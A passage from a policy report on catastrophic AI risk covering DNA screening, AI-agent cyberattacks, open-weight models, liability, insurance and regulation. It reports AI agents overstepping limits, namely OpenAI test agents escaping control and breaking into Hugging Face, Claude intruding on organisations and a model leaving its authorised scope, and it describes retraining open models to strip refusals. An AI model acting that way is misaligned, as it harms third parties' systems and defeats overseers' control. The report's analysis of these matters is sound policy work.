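It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier. Bills in both chambers would move towards this. The Senate version would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The idea has unusually wide support, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June asking for mandatory screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Their support appears sincere, but DNA suppliers would bear the cost instead of AI developers.

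Even a law that covered the whole American market would leave two weaknesses. First, many DNA suppliers are abroad, including about 34% of the world's total in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers, which would spread screening without a treaty. That incentive is weaker for suppliers with few American customers. Second, Gammack warns that comparing sequences with known pathogens becomes less reliable as AI helps to design sequences unlike anything in nature. The new policy assigns the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test screening programs and set standards for them, if funding is available.

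### Automated break-ins in 2026

On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that criminals and other hackers had been using ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents, for cyberattacks since at least August. ARTEX was originally a tool for authorised security testing and works with models from many developers. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, they took personal information on about 67,000 people. They also compromised customers of a cloud backup service, which exposed more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts.

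The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed with a warning on 30 November. It had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). CISA did not say how many. It said the tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations but do not change their techniques or the flaws they target, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

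More attacks can matter as much as better ones. Suppose an attempted break-in works against 1 organisation in 100. A gang that can attack 20 organisations a month has an 18% chance of getting into at least one. If AI agents let it attack 1,000 a month, it can expect to get into about ten without becoming more skilled. The agents' speed adds to the problem because people need time to respond. Florian Roth, a security researcher at Nextron Systems, told Help Net Security that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline still takes an hour.

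Other governments have reported similar cases. India's computer emergency team described a campaign in which AI tools cut the time between first access and damage from days to a few hours, according to Business Standard. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-assisted attack on government systems in July. The security company Dream said the attacker mapped 21 connected systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records in about four days. Some reports called the attack fully autonomous, but a security executive quoted in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* objected that people still chose the targets and set the goals.

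Google came closer to evidence of full automation. *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* (Kumari) describes an exposed server on which Google found a system for turning software updates into attacks without human help. The server's contents are good evidence of what its owner built, but weaker evidence of how many organisations the owner harmed.

Some of the most alarming claims are still unconfirmed. In December, The New York Times cited US officials in linking ARTEX to suspected Chinese intrusions into FBI and Agriculture Department systems. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's alert did not make that link, and China denies involvement.

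The official reports show that attackers use AI agents often and successfully, but not how many of the break-ins would have happened without AI, because there is no comparison group like the one in the laboratory trial. The damage they describe is mostly stolen data and unauthorised access, well short of mass casualties. A catastrophe would probably come from an attack on a hospital network, a power grid or a widely used supplier. Of the reported cases, the one involving the backup service comes closest to an attack on a shared component.

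Because the techniques are familiar, ordinary defences still work against them. CISA recommends exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching faster, strengthening login checks and dividing networks into sections to limit how far an intruder can go. Today's tools are also easy to notice. Ireland's cyber agency advises organisations to set up decoy systems, which fast and careless agents are likely to touch. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that researchers expect the tools to become harder to spot as they improve.

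### The dispute over open models

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters and account checks. The model still refuses dangerous requests, but further training can remove those refusals. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that researchers have recovered hazardous information about pandemic pathogens this way. In the earlier example, four independent layers would let through 1 dangerous attempt in 10,000. If only the DNA supplier's check remained, 1 in 10 would get through.

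The developer also cannot recall copies of a released model. ARTEX is a program that directs models rather than a model itself, but it illustrates the difficulty. Its creator withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but in early November researchers could still see more than 1,600 copies running on the internet. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because they were capable and fairly cheap, and had no observable guardrails in this kind of work.

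Supporters of open models reply that closed models can be misused too. The hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 used a closed model, and Amazon found thieves stealing access keys for AI models on a large scale, then using the stolen keys to pay for further thefts. Supporters argue that open models should be judged by how much they add to what attackers can already get from the internet and from imperfectly guarded products. The laboratory trial measured a difference of this kind, which was small for novices using mid-2025 models.

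Open models also have benefits. A hospital can use one to search its own network for flaws without sending confidential records to another company, and independent researchers can examine the weights. If a few companies control all the capable models, they decide who may use them and at what price. Such control is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, since the experts in the MIT study put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation at 18% by 2030 without new measures. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, calls responsible openness essential in his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues.

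If open models catch up with closed ones after nine months, even perfect safeguards on a closed model keep a new ability out of general circulation for only about nine months. The delay helps only if someone uses it to put other defenses in place. Suppose a closed model had gained a dangerous biological ability in November 2026, when the White House issued its screening policy, and open models had matched it six months later. Anyone could then have downloaded a model with that ability about five months before the policy took full effect.

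The average lag of open models behind closed ones across many tests can mislead, because the gap may be wide in biology and narrow in routine hacking. For simple break-ins the lag hardly matters, since cheap models that anyone can already get are good enough for attackers. Withholding the next open model would do little to stop those attacks and would deprive defenders of a useful tool. The case for delay is stronger in biology, where a new ability may not have spread yet and a pandemic can't be fixed with a patch the way a software flaw can.

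Instead of choosing between full release and none, a developer can first give the weights only to vetted researchers, or publish the model without its most dangerous abilities. For models trained on genetic data, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a way of locking the weights that makes later training less effective at restoring restricted abilities. Even if most people can't break such a lock, one person who does can share the unlocked copy with everyone else.

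## Why liability and insurance may not prevent very large losses

A developer that releases a model with weak safeguards saves the cost of building better ones. If someone gets around them and uses the model to start an epidemic, nearly all the harm falls on people who never dealt with the company. Economists call such harm an external cost because the people who bear it didn't decide on the activity that caused it. Rushing a release also imposes external costs. A developer that skips two months of testing gains two months of revenue, while everyone whose bank or hospital the model might disrupt shares the added risk.

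Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, is the traditional remedy. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would treat it like any other expense, and no official would have to tell it which precautions to take. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an analysis that appeared in a law journal in 1984, named four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better:

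- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether the party that causes the harm could pay for all of it
- whether that party might never face a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, concluded that liability is suitable for ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment usually need direct rules as well. A catastrophic AI failure would resemble those hazards most clearly in that the harm could far exceed what the developer owns.

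### A precaution that doesn't pay

Lawyers call someone who can't pay what a court orders "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. A person with $30,000 loses the same amount whether an accident makes them liable for $30,000 or $100,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose only $100 million.

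Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $500 billion. The expected loss to society is $500 million a year. Longer testing would halve the chance, reducing that expected loss by $250 million a year, and would cost the developer $100 million a year in staff and delayed sales. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so testing would reduce its own expected loss only from $10 million to $5 million a year. A developer that considered only its finances would therefore not do the longer testing.

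This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to be careful, because taking the required care frees it from liability. If courts regarded the longer testing as required care, doing that testing would cut the developer's expected payment from $10 million to zero.

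| Developer's assets | Yearly saving from testing under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| $200 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| $500 billion | $250 million | $500 million |

The testing therefore pays for itself only if the developer has more than $200 billion at stake under strict liability, or more than $100 billion under negligence. But under negligence, a developer that does the required testing pays nothing for the remaining risk, which is still $250 million a year here, so it has no financial reason to ask whether the model is worth releasing.

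The leading AI companies are much richer than the developer in this example. The biggest could cover many liabilities, though a major incident might overwhelm them, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times. Shareholders in a bankrupt company lose its market value as well as its cash, so the owners of a developer worth $300 billion would have reason to pay for the testing. But this incentive is weakest in a company falling behind its rivals, because it has less value left to lose and more to gain from a gamble.

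Some harms would cost more than any company is worth. The US Department of Transportation values the prevention of one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, a million deaths, the level described as catastrophic in the MIT study, would cost about $13 trillion. Managers may also take precautions because they don't want to kill anyone. That motive is probably important, but it does not come from liability.

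### Proving who caused the harm

A developer has even less incentive to test if it might never face a successful lawsuit. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the developer in the example would need more than $400 billion at stake, instead of $200 billion, for testing to be worth its cost under strict liability.

In the hypothetical blackout, it would be difficult to prove who was responsible for the losses. The electricity company could blame the developer for the agent's error about the line, and the developer could reply that the company should have installed a cut-off switch. Both could also blame the saboteur and the three neighbouring companies whose agents made the outage larger. A court would have to estimate how many homes would have kept their power if each party had acted differently.

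American law on AI liability is still unsettled. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have usually treated software as a service, so it is unclear whether strict liability for defective products applies to language models. Negligence claims will probably depend on causation. Even if a court treats a model as a product, National Law Review notes, a design defect may be hard to prove, because often nobody can say precisely why a model produced a particular output. A lawsuit by Florida may test some of these questions. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026 under strict liability, negligence and several other theories.

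### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over attacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. It was the first state lawsuit over these attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs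 the social value of unsafe tests.

The cause of the Hugging Face attack is unusually easy to establish because OpenAI itself traced it to its own agents. The dispute is mostly about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The California Attorney General calls it "entirely foreseeable" in the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped.

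OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This reply could help the state, because the harm was easier to foresee if every lab knew about the problem. It could also help OpenAI, which can argue that it was as careful as anyone else in the industry if no lab has solved the problem.

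The lawsuit also shows how much a plaintiff depends on the defendant's records. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this is the company's own count, not a list of confirmed cyberattacks. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A hospital suing after a failure would not have the attorney general's power to subpoena the developer before filing.

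The state mainly wants to change OpenAI's conduct. It has asked the court to order safer testing, make the company give up any profits from unlawful conduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000. If it counted one for each of a million users who saw a misleading safety statement, they would owe $5 billion. The penalties would depend on how the court counts violations rather than on how large a catastrophe the tests risked.

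No court has yet ruled on either claim. The state seeks an order about future testing, so a victory could prevent some harm directly. An ordinary claim for compensation prevents harm only by deterring developers who fear having to pay damages. But to issue the order, a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires, much as a regulator would.

### Strict liability and damages for near misses

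In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed ways to strengthen liability. He would treat the development and use of some advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that strict liability applied. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, which helps when the company holds the evidence. But they would still have to prove causation, and the developer still couldn't pay more than it owned.

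Strict liability can also discourage useful work. Suppose a diagnostic model brings patients $1 billion a year in benefits and causes $200 million of harm, but its developer earns only $150 million from it. If it had to pay for all the harm, the developer would withdraw the model, although patients as a whole are much better off with it. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that when an activity is worth more to society than to the firm, replacing lawsuits with regulation can be efficient. Weil's proposal is easier to defend for systems that could cause a catastrophe than for AI in general.

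Weil's second idea deals with the limit on what a company can pay. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a developer caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had money.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example also has a 10% chance each year of a small break-in that does $10 million of damage, and that the same faults cause both the break-ins and the possible catastrophe. There would then be 100 break-ins for every catastrophe, so the punitive damages for each break-in would have to be a hundredth of $500 billion, or $5 billion, which the developer can pay. If longer testing also halved the chance of a break-in, it would save the developer about $250 million a year, so the developer would choose to test for longer.

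A court would have trouble setting the right award. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the correct award would be $500 million instead of $5 billion, and nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to know which figure is right. Experts already disagree about Amodei's forecast of a botnet run by AI agents, and a jury would have to choose a probability despite that disagreement.

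An award of $5 billion for $10 million of damage would also conflict with American law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be 500 times the compensation. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's plan would require a change in the law.

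Concealment may be the most serious practical problem. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into learned of it only because Anthropic checked its own records and told them. A developer that faced a $5 billion award for each such discovery would have a strong reason not to check its records.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could make more money available to victims, and lower premiums could reward a developer for taking care before any accident. But a company that can't pay for a catastrophe has little reason to buy full cover. At a fair price, insuring against the whole $500 billion loss would cost the developer $500 million a year, and 98% of that would cover losses it would not otherwise bear.

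A law could make insurance compulsory. If premiums tracked risk exactly, longer testing would lower the developer's premium by 0.05% of the amount insured. This saving would exceed the $100 million cost only if the law required more than $200 billion of cover. (If the developer's own $10 billion also stayed at risk, the figure would be $190 billion.)

Insurers sell nothing close to the amount of cover needed. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, a four-thousandth of that amount. Hindustan Times quotes George Lewin-Smith, who heads the AI insurer Testudo, as saying that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

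Insurers can bear one large loss more easily than many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral. He worries more about a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Insurance normally relies on only a few customers having a bad year at the same time. That fails when the customers all depend on the same model, like the ten hospitals that shared a triage tool.

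In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. W. R. Berkley's wording would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. American International Group (AIG) also asked for permission but said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that the broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. A narrower form leaves physical harm covered. The office's parent company, Verisk, is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

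Many traditional insurance policies still cover losses that involve AI, as the law firm Jones Day noted in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026). Leading cyber insurers now state expressly that they cover security failures caused by AI, but their limits for such claims can be low. In one example from Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. The article adds that cyber policies often assume an intruder, so they may not pay when a company's own AI agent deletes its records with a valid password. The insurance broker Marsh has told leading insurers that if they exclude AI, it will advise clients to go elsewhere.

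Most of these changes concern businesses that use AI, not the developers of frontier models. Their effect on safety depends on how much the business owns. A large bank that loses its insurance has more of its own money at stake and may supervise its AI agents more closely. A small clinic may go bankrupt after a serious error and leave its patients without compensation.

Even a small policy can improve safety if the insurer inspects what it insures. Specialist insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely a model is to make errors, which works as a kind of audit. But a $1 billion policy for the developer in the example would have a fair premium of only $1 million a year, which would not pay for much inspection of a frontier model.

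*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to increase care when insurers can observe it and reduce it when they can't. An insurer can check that a developer has isolated its test computers from the internet, but can't easily check whether the night staff will stop an important test when an alarm sounds. Insurance would also leave the company with less to lose if the staff didn't stop the test.

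### Borrowing from nuclear power

Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials want the US government to pay for AI losses above a certain level. The American nuclear industry has had special arrangements for very large losses since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Today each plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide how to handle any further losses.

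When operators pool their liability, each has a financial interest in its competitors' safety. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up a joint institute that inspects their plants. Frontier AI developers understand one another's technology better than most insurers do, so they might make good inspectors, but they would have to reveal valuable secrets to their rivals.

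The main obstacle is that there are so few frontier developers. Suppose five of them, each with $10 billion, agreed to use all their money to cover a catastrophe caused by any member. The pool would hold $50 billion, a tenth of the $500 billion loss. If one member did the longer testing, the pool's expected payments would fall by $25 million a year. The other four would gain $20 million of that, so they would have a reason to press for the testing, but its $100 million cost would still exceed the saving to all five.

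A government backstop would get more money to victims, but a free one would not encourage care, because the developer would still save only $5 million by testing. If the government instead charged a fee equal to the expected loss above $10 billion, testing would cut the fee from $490 million a year to $245 million, and the developer would test. To set that fee, officials would need to know how likely a catastrophe was and how much testing reduced the chance, which is most of what they would need to know to require the testing directly.

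Unlimited liability has not ensured that nuclear operators can pay for very large accidents. Japanese law sets no cap on a nuclear operator's liability, but after the Fukushima accident in 2011, the plant's owner, Tepco, could not meet the claims without public money, and the state took control of the company.

### What lawsuits do better than regulators

A good argument for liability is that developers may know more than regulators about how to reduce risk. For example, a developer's engineers may know of a $20 million change that reduces the risk as much as the $100 million of testing. A regulator who hadn't heard of the change would require the testing, whereas a developer that expected to pay for the harm would choose the change. The regulator's list of precautions would also go out of date, while a general duty to take reasonable care applies to each new model without an amendment.

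California's lawsuit is some evidence that liability can adapt faster than regulation. Bonta filed it less than four months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, under general laws that predate AI agents. In the same week, an expert panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended new binding rules for AI, but legislators could not propose bills until they returned on 7 December, according to CalMatters. However, OpenAI could contest the lawsuit for years while it trains several more generations of models.

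aicentral claims that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government. They certainly changed their policy forms quickly. So far, though, many have used that speed to reduce their own exposure, which protects the insurer without necessarily making any model safer.

Shavell (2012) showed that the negligence rule costs less to enforce than regulation because courts examine a company's conduct only after it has caused harm. If 200 companies use a risky tool and one has an accident, a court studies one company in detail, while a regulator might have to inspect all 200. This is a large advantage for common accidents, but with a $500 billion catastrophe, the detailed examination would start only after the loss.

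In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that it is generally best to use the two together, because regulators know too little about risk and liability deters less when companies escape lawsuits or can't pay. The developer with $10 billion would bear the full cost of a $2 billion outage if victims could prove their case, so liability gives it good reason to use its engineers' knowledge to prevent one. But it would bear only 2% of the cost of a $500 billion catastrophe. The effect of a rule requiring the longer testing in advance would not depend on the developer's wealth, and the threat of lawsuits would still encourage the developer to take cheap precautions that regulators had not thought of.

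## Voluntary commitments or binding rules

A developer might also do the longer testing because it has promised to. Several leading developers have published safety frameworks, which state the risks they test for, the level of risk at which they act, and what they do then. But a company can change its own commitments, and it is most tempted to do so when a competitor is close behind.

### Two developers in a race

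Suppose developers A and B each have a new model and can either test it for two more months or release it now. The table shows each developer's profit in billions of dollars, after subtracting what it expects to pay for accidents.

| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 12 |
| A releases now | A earns 12, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

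Both developers earn more if both test ($10 billion each) than if both release early ($6 billion each). But if B tests, A earns $12 billion by releasing early and only $10 billion by testing. If B releases early, A earns $6 billion by doing the same and only $3 billion by testing. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so they earn $6 billion each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test doesn't change the payoffs in the table. An expected penalty of more than $3 billion for releasing early would make testing the better choice for both, and each would earn $10 billion instead of $6 billion.

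The conclusion depends on the numbers, though. Suppose an accident at one company would scare away the other's customers too, so that releasing alone earns 9 instead of 12. A then does best by testing if it is more than 75% sure that B will test. In that case the companies need reliable evidence that the other will test more than penalties, and a voluntary scheme with outside auditors might provide it.

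Voluntary commitments are also easier to sustain when companies compete repeatedly. Under the original numbers, if one early release led both companies to stop testing for good, the company that broke its promise would gain $2 billion once and lose $4 billion in every later round. A developer therefore has a reason to keep its word if it expects many more rounds, but not if it thinks the next model will decide the whole competition.

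### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the clearest evidence for the race argument, because Anthropic made pausing depend on how close its rivals were. The new policy did commit Anthropic to risk reports, which outsiders can check.

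The case of Claude Mythos 5.1 is harder to interpret. Anthropic launched the model for approved partners on 1 September, reportedly after declining to submit it to Britain's AISI for testing. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time AISI had not evaluated an Anthropic model before release. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would keep further models from the institute.

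Anthropic reportedly let American testers in, which it would have had little reason to do if it had simply been in a hurry. Government pressure is another possible explanation. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. The episode is therefore weak evidence of a race. It is better evidence that voluntary access is fragile, since AISI had no legal right to the model whatever the reason for the refusal.

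On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord calls for four layers of control at each company: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

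The outside auditors are the most promising part of the accord, because they could give each company the evidence it needs about the others. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the auditors report to the company's own board. Rivals may learn little from six audits that use different methods. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could partly solve this problem.

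Voluntary restraint has still had real effects. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company that acted only on the payoff table would have released it. OpenAI had also let AISI test the earlier GPT-6 Astra before its public release, IT Pro reports. Anthropic voluntarily searched its own records for break-ins and disclosed what it found.

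The companies gave something up with these decisions, though perhaps less than the table suggests. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it gave up an upgrade rather than its main product. It also acted after the Hugging Face attack had led to investigations of the company and calls for new laws. The prospect of binding rules may be one reason companies behave well voluntarily.

### The RAND Delphi study

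The research organisation RAND asked 24 experts based in the United States which legal and policy measures would do most to make developers reduce the risk of catastrophe (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). The experts evaluated 11 categories of measures in three rounds. Like the MIT study, the RAND study used the Delphi method, but its panel was much smaller.

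The panel found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising categories. It found mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. However, the experts considered most of the 11 categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility.

An expert may think that mandatory audits would prevent accidents and still rate them as unpromising because Congress won't require them, so the ranking doesn't show that audits don't work. Feasibility clearly mattered, since the experts became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories as the rounds went on and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. Desirability probably mattered too, because the strictest measures ranked lowest, but the overall ranking does not separate the two. The study therefore gives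 decent evidence about what the panel expected American politics to allow, but less about which measures would reduce risk.

The evidence is also old. The survey ran in January and February 2025, about a year and a half before the Hugging Face attack and before California, New York or Illinois had a frontier AI law. Illinois has since required annual independent audits, starting in 2028, although the panel had placed such audits among the least promising options. But Romanosky and colleagues also concluded that progress might depend on the states and on voluntary measures, which has been about right so far.

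They also suggested practical improvements that don't require a major deal in Congress, such as a legal safe harbour that protects researchers from lawsuits when they look for flaws in a model in good faith. Another RAND report, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, considers how markets and networks of organisations could reward safety. For instance, a large hospital group could refuse to buy any model without an outside audit. That pressure works best on harms that customers suffer themselves, and a hospital has less reason to pay extra for protection against a botnet that attacks someone else.

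### Acting under uncertainty

Much of the case against binding rules rests on uncertainty. A rule imposes costs as soon as it takes effect, even if the catastrophe it is meant to prevent was never likely. Legislators may also regulate the wrong thing, and a law takes longer to correct than a company policy. Supporters of regulation reply that the short record so far is compatible with a high risk as well as a low one.

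Both sides tend to rely on a decision rule without naming it. Under cost-benefit analysis, a government adopts a measure if the expected harm it prevents is larger than its cost. Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. If the chance without the rule is 2%, the rule prevents an expected $5 billion of harm a year and is worth adopting. At 0.1%, it prevents only $250 million and is not. The break-even point is 0.8%, and nobody can currently say whether the real figure is higher or lower.

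The precautionary principle is an alternative in this situation. In the mild form that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger forms require whoever creates the risk to prove that the activity is safe. Someone who applied the principle strictly would adopt the $2 billion rule at either probability.

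But the same reasoning would also support a rule costing $200 billion, and delay has its own dangers. Researchers used frontier models to find the decades-old flaws in PHP. If a government had held those models back as a precaution, the flaws would have stayed open until someone else, possibly a criminal, found them.

The two approaches overlap most on cheap measures that produce information. An incident-reporting scheme that costs $20 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the same catastrophe by 0.004 percentage points. It also helps establish whether the world is above or below the break-even point.

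In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national safety duties for frontier developers. Outside reviewers would assess whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

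Taken literally, this standard is lenient. A model worth $100 billion a year to society could pass with any yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe below 20%. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also compare the cost of each further precaution with its benefit. If $100 million of testing would halve a 10% risk of such a catastrophe, it would save an expected $25 billion. Skipping it would be absurd, even though the model would meet the standard without it. The bill leaves room for regulations to close this gap.

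### Resilience instead of restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against strict rules and propose an alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when a technology improves quickly. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, so they prefer measures that help across many possible futures. They call this approach resilience, and it includes better defences at the places attackers would target, many independent defenders, and early warning of problems.

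Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands. These policies are hard to enforce, and if they succeed, everyone depends on a few companies, whose failures then affect everyone. The ten hospitals that share one triage tool would be an example.

The events of 2026 provide evidence for and against this view. Defences at the target worked when Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents and when an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code from an agent in AISI's tests. But OpenAI's agents had already spread through Hugging Face's systems before the company locked them out, and many organisations have weaker defences. Resilience also helps less when the harm can't be reversed, as with deaths in a pandemic.

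The disagreement is narrower than it seems. DNA screening strengthens a defence outside AI, but it has a serious gap as long as some suppliers can opt out, so resilience may itself need binding rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency and incident reporting. Their argument is much stronger against limits on who may build or release models than against regulation in general.

### Moats, small firms and China

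Regulation can protect the companies it restrains. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator, or over the rules, to turn them to its advantage. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could be "moat digging", or raising barriers against newcomers, Mondaq reports. OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois before they passed, the reporter Rebecca Kern said in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

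But a company caught in the race would also lobby for rules, because a penalty that applied to both developers would raise its profit. The content of the rules is a better guide to motive than the lobbying. Rules meant to shield big developers from competition would have to burden small competitors, whereas the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. With thresholds like these, regulatory capture seems more likely to produce weak rules than to keep out competitors, as the big developers steer legislators towards requiring what they already do. Voluntary schemes don't protect against that, since the six signatories of the White House Accord plan to develop the standards themselves.

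Compliance costs also fall unevenly. If a rule costs $3 million a year in lawyers and paperwork, that is 30% of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $10 million and 0.03% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warns that some small services may leave states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

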